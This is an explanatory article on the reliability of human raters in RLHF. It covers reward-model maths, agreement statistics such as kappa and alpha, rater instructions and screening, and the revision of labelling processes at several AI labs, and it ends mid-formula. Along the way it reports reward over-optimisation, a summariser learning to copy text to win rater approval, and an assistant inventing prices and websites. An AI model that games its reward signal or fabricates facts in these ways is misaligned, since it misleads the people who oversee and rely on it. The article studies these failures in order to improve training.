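# How reliable are the human raters who train AI models? Instructions, iteration, and agreement as a measure of truth

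## What do human raters do in training, and what would make them reliable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A model trained only on prediction reproduces whatever its training text contained, including falsehoods and abuse. In RLHF, people then read the model's answers and say which they prefer, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely.

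Here, a rater is anyone whom a developer pays or asks to make these judgements (also called an annotator, labeller or AI trainer), and a label is the judgement that the rater records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two research groups that independently proposed in 2011 to infer a goal from comparisons between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. The idea appealed because, for many tasks, people can recognise success but nobody can write down a formula for it.

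Summarising text is a task of that sort. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a project at the AI company OpenAI. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitating examples, the figure was 43%. Raters' preferences were again the measure, so the result counts as an improvement only as far as one trusts the raters.

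RLHF is now only one part of the process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it within "post-training", the set of steps that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. AI models now supply some of the comparisons too, and outsiders do not know what share they supply for the latest systems.

### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is a confident yes, with the claim that the wall is the only human-made structure visible at that distance and a line about its length. Answer B, which is correct, is no, because the wall is only a few metres wide, too narrow to make out from some 384,000 kilometres away. A rater who remembers being told at school that the wall is visible reads both answers, finds A clear and informative, and chooses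 A.

That click goes into a dataset with many thousands of others. Stiennon and colleagues published 64,832 such comparisons. The developer uses them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model that could already summarise, adding a new final layer with one output. The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

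P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score for a given prompt does not change the probability.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters actually made. Each comparison carries a penalty of −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training lowers the average penalty. Say a share p of raters choose A, and write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The average penalty is then

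−p ln sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − sigmoid(d)).

The slope of the loss is sigmoid(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where sigmoid(d) = p, which means d = ln(p / (1 − p)). If 75% of raters prefer A, the fitted gap is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. A 60% majority gives a gap of about 0.4, and a 90% majority gives about 2.2.

The gap is 1.1 whatever the reason the 75% chose A. Some of them may believe that the wall is visible from the Moon, while others may have no view and like the firm tone or the extra line of detail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, says that the score stands for whatever aspects of the answer the rater was using. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the case that matters most for factual accuracy, a rater who rewards confidence when the answer is wrong. The summarisation project measured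 the effect of one side feature, length. Its feedback-trained models had learned to write longer summaries, and differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters, and a model of the same size trained by imitation.

The choice of pairs also limits what the reward model can learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if the rejected answer is always obviously bad, the comparisons may teach coarse preferences about format and refusals but little about subtle truthfulness. When each pair gets only one label, a single pair can't produce a figure like 75%. The reward model estimates something like that figure by generalising across similar pairs, so a habit among raters, such as favouring the firmer of two answers, carries over into its scores.

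Kaufmann and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry formula as a model of a possibly noisy rater, who has a real underlying preference but sometimes reports the opposite. On this reading, the 25% who chose B truly preferred A and made random errors. In the Great Wall case those raters were right, and the formula has no term that could represent this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a related objection to the idea that pooling many raters recovers a neutral "human preference". According to the survey, the pooled score summarises a rule for combining people, and that rule depends on whom the developer sampled and how the fitting weighs them.

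In the last stage the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues trained against the score minus a second term:

R = r(x, y) − β ln[ π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the two π's are the probabilities that the model under training and the original model assign to that answer. The term lowers the reward for answers that the model under training is much more likely to produce than the original model was, and β sets how strongly. This keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more reliable.

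Raters take no direct part in this stage. Their labels have already shaped the score, which now applies to prompts no rater saw. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train directly on the raters' comparisons. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that almost all the questions about raters apply unchanged to these methods.

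### Reliable, valid, accurate

Most of the same raters will choose A again if they are asked about the Great Wall a month later, and so will most new raters who grew up with the same story. The label is reliable in the sense that repeating the measurement gives the same result, but it is wrong if the developer wanted to know which answer is true.

Validity is missing here. A label is valid if it measures what the developer wants it to measure. A fair test is whether the label would have changed if the facts had been different. A rater who judges by tone would have given the same label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a milder case, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This rater would pass any test of consistency while answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind.

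Accuracy is the share of labels that match the truth. In practice, developers measure it against gold labels, which they treat as correct because experts or a slower, more careful process produced them. High accuracy does not guarantee validity. If 90 of 100 answers are true, a rater who marks every answer "true" without reading scores 90% accuracy and perfect reliability but has measured nothing. A rater who looks up each claim and occasionally misreads a source does measure truth, with some error. A developer can reduce that error with more time, better sources or a second opinion, whereas more labels from the rater who never reads add no information.

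Reliability still matters because a rater whose verdict on the same claim changes from day to day cannot be tracking a fact that doesn't change.

### Three ways to measure agreement

Gold labels are expensive, so developers more often check raters against one another. The plainest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to read and easy to misread. Let two raters each judge 100 answers as true or false, and let each of them mark 90 as true:

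| | Rater 2: true | Rater 2: false |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: true | 82 | 8 |
| Rater 1: false | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds respectable. But two people who each stamped "true" on 90 answers picked at random would both say "true" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both say "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone yields 82%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, counts only the agreement beyond that:

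kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The figure is low because the raters rarely agreed on which answers were false. Of the 18 answers that at least one rater marked false, both raters marked only two false, and random marking would have produced one. For a developer who hires raters to catch false statements, those two answers are about the only useful agreement between the pair.

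Had each rater marked 50 answers true instead of 90, the same agreement rate of 84% would have meant a kappa of 0.68.

Kappa depends on how common false answers are as well as on how accurate the raters are, which is a particular weakness in factual work. Suppose two raters each label answers correctly 90% of the time and make independent errors. They agree on 82% of the answers whether half are false or only one in ten is, but kappa is 0.64 in the first case and 0.39 in the second. A low kappa on a set of mostly true answers therefore does not by itself show that the raters are unreliable, and two projects cannot compare their kappas without also comparing the answers they rated.

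Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the table, the raters disagree on 16 answers. Shuffling all 200 labels and pairing them at random would give about 18.1 disagreements per 100 pairs, so alpha is 1 − 16/18.1, or about 0.12, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is better suited to messier data because it can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings. This is useful in large projects where each rater sees only some of the items. On a seven-point scale, it can also count a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. These cut-offs are conventions, as are those used for kappa.

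None of the three formulas uses the correct answers. They still set an upper limit on accuracy, but not a lower one. On a true-or-false question, one of two raters who disagree must be wrong, so the 16 disagreements in the table mean that at least 16 of the 200 labels are wrong and the pair's average accuracy is at most 92%. The raters may both be right about all 84 answers on which they agree, or both wrong about many of them. A majority vote among more raters does not correct a mistake that most of them share.

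### What are the raters for?

A low kappa is a problem only if the raters should agree, and whether they should depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne, at the University of Toronto, finds three reasons in the research literature, mostly unstated, and calls them extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters stand in for the system's designers, who have opinions about what makes a good answer but no time to judge every answer. A rater is mistaken whenever their judgement differs from the one the designers would have made, and the designers may overrule a rater without further thought because their own view is the standard. The natural check is to compare raters' labels with gold labels that the designers write themselves. Agreement between raters is also a reasonable check, because they are all aiming at the same standard. Coyne places the summarisation project here, whose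 researchers defined a good summary as one that was good by their own judgement, along with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

When raters serve as evidence, their judgement gives the designers a reason to change their minds, as a witness's testimony or an instrument's reading would. Coyne distinguishes two versions of this account, according to what the evidence is about.

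A rating may concern a fact, such as whether a statement is true. A mistake is then a label that does not match the fact, even if the designer gave it. Raters need some basis for knowing the fact, whether expertise, first-hand experience, or a good source. Coyne accepts agreement as a check here, reasoning that people who look at the same fact should converge on it. But people who grew up with the same false story also agree. Agreement therefore supports a label only if there is some further reason to think the raters were in a position to know, although disagreement about a fact does prove that somebody is wrong.

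Raters may also provide evidence of what a community believes or values, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. The developer then needs to know how opinions vary. If 40% of a representative sample find the joke offensive, that percentage is the finding, and pushing raters towards consensus would lose that information. Coyne advises against using either agreement scores or gold labels for this purpose. A rater who reports an honest reaction has made no mistake, but the results can still be misleading if the sample leaves out part of the community.

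Authority is the least familiar of the three. Raters here resemble a small legislature. Their decision binds the developer because they are a random or representative sample of the public and because the developer has agreed to be bound. There is no independent standard to judge a label against, so a rater asked about harm can hardly be mistaken, unless they give a view that nobody could reasonably call a view about harm. The procedure can still go wrong, because the sample may be skewed or the designers may drop the raters who disagree with them. Agreement is again the wrong check, just as it would be strange to judge a legislature by how often its members vote alike. Coyne's example is "jury learning", a 2022 technique in which the developer chooses which groups of raters, in what proportions, decide how a system classifies a comment.

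Factual accuracy falls under evidence, in the branch that concerns facts. Coyne gives the example of a model's statement about the dose of a medicine, and argues that the matter is objective and the designers have no better access to it than the raters do. This is a reason not to use the designers as the standard, but it doesn't show that the raters should be the standard, since a crowd worker with no training in pharmacy knows no more about doses than a software engineer. Coyne's own rule for choosing raters solves this problem, because under it a developer should select them for expertise in the subject and may exclude people who lack it. The same problem arises with a gold label that a designer wrote from memory, because it tests whether raters agree with the designer, which is extension again.

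Some questions that involve facts don't belong here. Coyne assigns to authority the question of whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Although the winner is a matter of fact, whether the model should take a stance is a policy question, on which the public arguably has a claim to be heard.

An ordinary comparison combines all of this in one judgment. A rater comparing two answers has to weigh truth against tone, length and tact, and usually has to guess whose standard to apply: the company's, the public's, or their own. Coyne suspects that this guessing partly explains the low agreement many projects report, and proposes that developers collect separate labels for separate qualities, each with its own raters, wording and checks. This costs more, and Coyne concedes that it leaves open how much each quality should count when the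 scores are combined, though a single overall preference also weights the qualities, in a way nobody chose. For the Great Wall pair, developers would ask which answer is true separately from which reads better, so a rater could say they enjoyed answer A without endorsing its claim about astronomy.

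## How much do the instructions change the labels?

The question raters answer can change a label, as with the Great Wall pair, and so can anything else the developer writes for them.

### What the instructions contain

Two papers include enough of their rater instructions to show what such instructions usually contain. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat assistant at Anthropic.

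The wording of the question can suggest whose standard a rater should apply. One of Coyne's examples, "Which best fits company policy?", will make a rater think about the employer. A question that opens with "Given what you know" calls on the rater's own knowledge, and asking whether most people would find an answer offensive makes the rater guess how others would react. Coyne points to a large body of research in which tiny differences in wording substantially changed people's answers.

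Developers then define their criteria. OpenAI told raters that in tasks such as summarising, a truthful output uses only information from the supplied text. A rater who takes this literally has to mark down a summary that adds facts from elsewhere, even correct ones.

Criteria also conflict, so raters need an order of priority. Suppose a user wants a lively advertisement for a herbal tea. One answer is accurate but dull, and the other is lively but claims that the tea cures insomnia. A rater who puts helpfulness first may well choose the lively one, while a rater who puts truthfulness first should choose the dull one.

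Examples and edge cases clarify what the definitions leave open. Anthropic showed its raters an example in which a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs and the assistant answers $317 for 8 October. Anthropic called this answer "terrible", though a rater might like its precision, because the assistant had no access to prices. It considered a flat refusal reasonable, and a reply that admitted the limit and then estimated a few hundred dollars better still. OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Raters should mark down the reply "It's not totally clear", because a truthful answer would reject the false premise.

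Finally, the instructions specify which sources a rater may use. A rater with a search engine can find out in a minute that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon, but one who has to judge from memory, or from a quotation printed beside the answer, may never learn this.

### InstructGPT: long instructions and screened raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and chose them partly by how well they agreed with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs that the researchers had already labelled. The soft cut-off was 75% agreement on each task. Those who passed received detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. They then ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt.

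When raters produced the training labels, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. Raters could still rank the more helpful output higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. For the tea advertisement, a rater would have to make all three judgements, and two careful raters could easily differ on whether "cures insomnia" is medical advice.

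Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. The reward model therefore learned from labels made under one order of priorities, and the final raters used another. Raters still preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. It is unknown how many labels the change of order reversed, because finding out would require raters to judge the same outputs under both versions of the instructions.

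The training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. If chance agreement on a pair is 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. Screening raters for agreement with researchers evidently did not guarantee unusually high agreement among the raters. The two groups may have judged different outputs, however, so the gap does not show that screening did harm.

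In another test, the researchers divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four of them, and used the models to predict the fifth group's choices. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels were used in training. So the labels depended only a little on which raters supplied them. That could be because the raters had similar tastes or because they had all read the same instructions, and the test doesn't show which.

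Ouyang and colleagues suspect that one instruction affected the finished model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed the factors involved. OpenAI had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", a willingness to admit uncertainty, and the researchers think raters may have rewarded hedging even when the answer was fairly clear. To confirm this, they would have to train a second model on labels collected without the instruction.

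Long instructions can also contain mistakes. For a task about toxic text, OpenAI asked raters to score how naturally each output continued a passage, from 1 for "not at all plausible" to 7 for excellent. Further down the same sheet, it said a plausible continuation would get a 2. It also mentioned a scale from 0 to 2, so the 2 is probably left over from an earlier version.

### Anthropic: room for the rater's own judgement

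Bai and colleagues mostly left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" to the raters, letting them "interpret these concepts as they see fit". A rater chatted with the assistant, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

Rather than filter raters by agreement, the team looked at its most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. It reasoned that people who write well and raise interesting subjects probably also judge answers well, and that writing is easier to check than labels. Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller dataset with more checking, but the crowd was small because so few people supplied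 most of the labels.

Researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. With two replies to choose from, that is a kappa of roughly 0.26. The team had already dropped comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference, so near-ties can't fully explain the low agreement. The 63% figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 72.6%, which measures how often raters agreed with each other and comes from different prompts.

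The team had reasons to distrust agreement as a test. When it asked raters to review one another's conversations, those who discussed difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because it is hard to choose between two replies to a hard question. Filtering raters by agreement would have penalised those who asked the most demanding questions. The models also changed often during the project, so what raters were judging kept changing.

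The instructions were also more detailed than the stated policy suggests. Raters could open a longer page of examples, and the most active ones discussed hard cases with the team on Slack. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful, asked them to check reasonable-sounding facts, and warned that the assistant had no internet access and would often invent websites. Raters still often preferred replies with links that did not work, though some of those choices may predate the warning, and the researchers had not expected much fact-checking in any case. An instruction to check facts has little effect unless raters are given time to follow it and someone checks that they do.

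Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, later read 6,501 items from Anthropic's published data and found that some of the replies marked as preferred were unethical. Loose instructions may be the cause, but a rater who has to choose between two bad replies must mark a bad one as preferred under any instructions.

### One question for each rule

OpenAI at first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful". Raters had to speculate too much about how someone might use the text, so OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a project around narrow questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a chat assistant called Sparrow with 23 rules, among them "Do not offer financial advice" and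 "Do not make statements which are threatening". A rater received one rule, tried to make the assistant break it, and recorded whether it did.

To see what the rules added, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations. In about half, a rater tried to make the assistant break one specific rule, and in the rest, a general rule against harmful statements. Two other raters then judged each conversation against each rule. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 on the general rule. It was 0.53 when the researchers combined the specific answers into a single verdict on whether the assistant had broken any specific harm rule. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.29 to 0.46 and 0.47 to 0.59, narrowly avoid overlapping. Alpha, like kappa, depends on how common violations are, so some of the gain could come from a difference in that rate between the two questions.

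A second comparison, in *Safe RLHF* (2023), had a similar result. Raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference between two responses. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. With separate questions, raters don't have to decide for themselves how to weigh one quality against the other.

The narrow questions also helped raters find problems. Raters given the general rule were shown the specific rules as examples, but they were less likely to draw out violations such as financial advice, apparently because these didn't occur to them. A model trained to detect violations also did better with the rules than without them, scoring 0.85 rather than 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

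One drawback was the labour required. To avoid fatigue, DeepMind let each rater judge at most five rules per conversation, so getting two judgements on each of 23 rules took at least ten raters per conversation. DeepMind did this only for the experiment.

A list of rules also misses whatever its author did not think of. In DeepMind's study, at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule contained harms that no specific rule covered, all involving misinformation or dangerous information. The raters found these harms only because they also had the general question.

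Splitting the work can also produce conflicting labels. DeepMind collected overall preferences separately, and many of the raters who gave them had never worked on the rules, so they may have favoured replies that broke one. The preference raters agreed 67% of the time when choosing among three replies, with an alpha of 0.44.

Raters can easily agree on a narrow question that doesn't measure what it was meant to measure. Sparrow's rule about false statements required the assistant to say only things that "could plausibly be true" and nothing obviously false. Many raters would pass Answer A about the Great Wall, and they would be applying the rule correctly.

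### Experiments that change only the instructions

The best-documented effect comes from the examples in the instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 test sets for language models. Crowd workers had written the questions after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a set followed one dominant pattern, as did 60.5% of the workers' questions. In one part of a set about time, every example began with "how long", and 87.6% of the workers' questions used the same phrase, although there are many other ways to ask about duration. Workers sometimes used a pattern more often than the examples did. In a set called Quoref, about 36% of the examples asked for a name in a similar way, as did nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

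For two of the sets, the researchers collected new questions without showing any samples, and the dominant pattern became much rarer, so the samples probably caused it. The pattern also affected training. Small models trained only on questions with the pattern scored an average of 55.9 on similar questions and 42.2 on the rest, while larger models scored 54.5 and 50.

These workers were writing questions, which leaves far more room for imitation than choosing between two finished answers. Parmar and colleagues did not test whether raters who choose between answers also pick up habits from examples, but they could. If every good answer in the instructions is long and polite, raters may come to treat length and politeness as signs of quality.

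Few researchers have changed only the instructions human raters read while keeping the outputs fixed, and those who have mostly measured agreement, not accuracy. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), raters labelled toxic language with or without written criteria. The criteria raised agreement among raters, but labels made with and without criteria agreed less with each other than the uninstructed raters' labels did among themselves. At least one kappa was negative, meaning less agreement than chance would produce. The criteria seem to have changed what raters counted as toxic as well as making them more consistent, although part of the gap could be because different people made some of the labels.

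Instructions can also make raters disagree more. *Activating the Annotator*, an October 2026 study, had two groups rate the harmfulness of the same 30 items on a five-point scale, and prompted one group to draw on their own lived experience. Ratings in that group were more spread out, with an entropy of 2.05 bits against 1.88 in the other group. Zero would mean that everyone chose the same point, and 2.32 an even spread over all five. Agreement, measured by alpha, was also lower, at 0.066 against 0.111. Both alpha values are close to chance because the researchers had picked items likely to divide people, so only the difference between the groups is informative.

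In other experiments, changing the instructions had mixed effects. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question that people answered when comparing behaviour in multi-step decision tasks, to move them towards judging by a particular formula. The new wording had a significant effect for some formulas in some settings but not for others. *AIR* (2025) varied the instructions for an AI model that stood in for the rater, then trained other models on its labels. When the rater had a basic prompt for comparing two answers, the trained models averaged 41.70 across several benchmarks. The average was 41.19 with guidelines added, 40.74 with explanations added, and 41.93 with both. More detailed instructions did not reliably lead to better training data from this AI rater, though people may respond differently.

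### Do detailed instructions only make raters copy the author?

If the person who writes the instructions wrongly believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, an example saying so will make raters agree more and be wrong more often. Ouyang and colleagues partly concede this objection when they write that InstructGPT is aligned to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the instructions and answered the raters' questions. Instructions are meant to have this influence when raters are only supposed to extend the designers' judgement, but it becomes a problem when the label is supposed to show whether a statement is true.

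Tests for new raters can have the same effect. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared research reports written by AI systems. To qualify, each rater had to match the researchers' labels on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs and then pass an interview with the lead rater. The stated purpose was to make sure everyone understood the four criteria in the same way, without imposing one taste. But a rater could fail the practice pairs either by misreading the criteria or by understanding them and weighing them differently from the researchers, and only the interview could show which had happened.

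Still, raters don't follow instructions very consistently. OpenAI screened its raters, gave them long instructions and constant access to the researchers, and they still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Even when raters agree on a label, they may have applied different instructions. In *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), four raters used 12 guidelines to decide whether sentences were subjective or objective. Two of them also recorded which guidelines applied, and their agreement score for those records was only 28.89 in one batch and 38.86 in another, where 100 would be perfect.

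How much an author's opinion affects the labels also depends on the kind of instruction. "Mark this claim as true" gives raters the author's conclusion. If the instruction is instead "Look the claim up in a current astronomy reference and mark it false if the reference contradicts it," a rater who follows it may label the claim differently than the author would have. The author still chooses the reference, and a bad choice can mislead every rater at once, but other people can inspect and correct that choice much more easily than an unstated opinion.

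Shorter instructions also leave labels open to outside influence, because raters rely more on what they already believe, including the story about the Great Wall, and on guesses about what their employer wants.

A direct test would use claims that the instructions' author is known to have got wrong. One group of raters would receive the author's examples, and another would receive only a procedure and a source. The researchers would then compare both sets of labels with the facts. If the objection is right, both groups would repeat the author's mistakes. None of the experiments above ran such a test.

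## What do revision, screening and monitoring of raters improve?

People who write instructions for raters can't foresee every way raters will read them or every shortcut raters will find. Two OpenAI summarisation projects, one from 2019 and the 2020 project described earlier, give the clearest record of a team discovering such a shortcut and rebuilding its process.

### 2019: raters reward copying

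Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters working through Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data, saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. Their instructions asked for a summary that was useful, accurate and clear on its own. The instructions called a summary bad if it included information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying.

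After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model copied 71% of its sentences whole from the Reddit posts and 98% from the news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred an even cruder summary, the first three sentences of the source, to the model's for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

Copied summaries were more often accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each source and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries managed only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. Raters told to penalise inaccuracy therefore had some reason to favour copied sentences. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives another explanation, which is that raters wanted to work quickly and could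 do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". This rule let them skip checking whether the summary covered the main point.

The agreement rates fit this explanation. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary 61% of the time, two raters 46% of the time, and a researcher and a rater only 38% of the time. Chance would give 25%. The raters seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not hold. The evidence is weak, though. The 38% has a margin of five points either way, and it comes from the paper's appendix, while the main text gives 46% for researchers and raters.

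The problem was harder to catch because the team collected labels while the model was training and typically wanted them back within about half an hour. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. Raters also had no quick way to warn the researchers. In a related task, raters chose cheerful continuations of stories and were instructed to reject sexually explicit text. A bug reversed the reward, and the model learned to write only explicit text while the researchers slept. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that any rater should be able to stop a training run, much as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

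### 2020: closer contact with raters

For *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. New raters practised on a shared set of pairs, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, come to office hours, or discuss disagreements on a video call. The team also sent out comparisons in large batches, which left time to check the labels before training on them.

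Each rater had to write down what the summaries seemed to mean before seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. It probably also made raters less able to use copied sentences as a shortcut, since they couldn't look for them without the post.

Raters chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020, so the raw agreement rates are not comparable. The table adds a kappa for each, assuming chance agreement of 25% in 2019 and 50% in 2020.

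| | 2019, Reddit posts | 2020, Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and researcher | 38% (kappa 0.17) | 77% (kappa 0.54) |
| Two researchers | 61% (kappa 0.48) | 73% (kappa 0.46) |

The researchers agreed with one another about as well in both years, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. Agreement between raters and researchers rose a lot. Even if the correct 2019 figure is 46%, its kappa would be only 0.28.

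In 2020, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, with a margin of error of two points, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a margin of four. This is not good evidence that raters did better or worse than researchers. A rater can also match researchers more often than they match each other. For example, if every pair has an answer most researchers would settle on, and each researcher independently gives that answer 84% of the time, two researchers agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of pairs. A rater who always gave the settled answer would match any one researcher 84% of the time.

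The 77% figure also somewhat overstates agreement across the project. It comes from the pairs that researchers had labelled most, all written by one model, and excludes any pair on which either person was indifferent. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% across the whole training set. Because OpenAI changed the hiring, pay, training, feedback and timing together, nobody can tell which change helped most.

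The raters still preferred longer summaries after revision, screening and monitoring. This preference may have persisted because whether it is a mistake depends on what the summary is for.

### The revision loop, step by step

Stiennon and colleagues followed one version of a general loop that starts with a pilot. They judged many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for everyone else. For a second task, scoring summaries on a scale, a small group tried out the draft instructions first.

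The next step is to collect disagreements during the main work. Most pairs in the project went to only one rater, which left no second label for comparison. So 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers occasionally labelled pairs too.

Then someone has to find the cause of each disagreement, because the label alone doesn't show it. Suppose a researcher chooses the correct answer about the Great Wall and a rater chooses the false one. The rater may have clicked without reading, may believe the story from school, or may have taken "better" to mean "more informative". On another item, the researcher may be wrong. Asking for reasons helps distinguish these cases. Ziegler and colleagues propose asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction, because two people who disagree about which fault is worst can often agree that both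 faults are real.

The remedy depends on the cause. A careless rater needs feedback or replacement, while a rater who misread the question needs a clearer one. A rater who believes the school story needs a source to consult. More practice at matching the researcher's answers would correct that one item but not the rater's other false beliefs. If comparing two responses forces raters to trade accuracy against coverage, the developer can ask about each separately.

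Finally, the team tests the change on new items, because raters may remember the answers to the old ones. The researchers themselves agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had already discussed with each other. Some of that gain may come from corrected mistakes, but a team that retested only on discussed items would learn little about how often its raters agree on new ones.

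### Why old labels stop being enough

Developers have to repeat this process and keep collecting labels, because training gradually moves the language model's output away from what raters judged. For example, a reward model trained on ordinary summaries with a few copied sentences among them may have no good basis for scoring a summary made entirely of copied sentences.

Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting 60,000 labels. Raters judged either outputs from the model as it changed during training or outputs from the original model only. Raters preferred the first approach's summaries for roughly two-thirds of the posts and articles. For the simpler task of continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, the two approaches did equally well with 5,000 labels each. Results varied a good deal between training runs, so the size of the gap in summarising is uncertain.

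In 2020, the team's first reward model learned from 10,790 comparisons, none involving a summary from a model trained on feedback. The data for the last version included more than 8,000 comparisons between two summaries from such models. When the team trained models harder and harder against one earlier reward model without adding fresh labels, the summaries improved at first, then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

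Raters' standards can shift when labels are collected over a longer period. In an early version of the 2019 project, raters gave scores from 1 to 10, and their scores drifted as they got used to the changing outputs. To check for such shifts, Stiennon and colleagues included in most batches a comparison between a human-written summary and one from a model trained only by imitation. A change in how often raters chose the model's summary would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the rate stayed about constant. This check cannot detect a bad habit that raters had from the start.

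### How much a short test reveals

A developer who wants to keep weak raters out usually gives applicants a test. Suppose the test has 20 items with gold labels and a pass mark of 85%, or 17 correct. If an applicant matches the gold label with probability p on each item, independently, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 17, 18, 19, 20,

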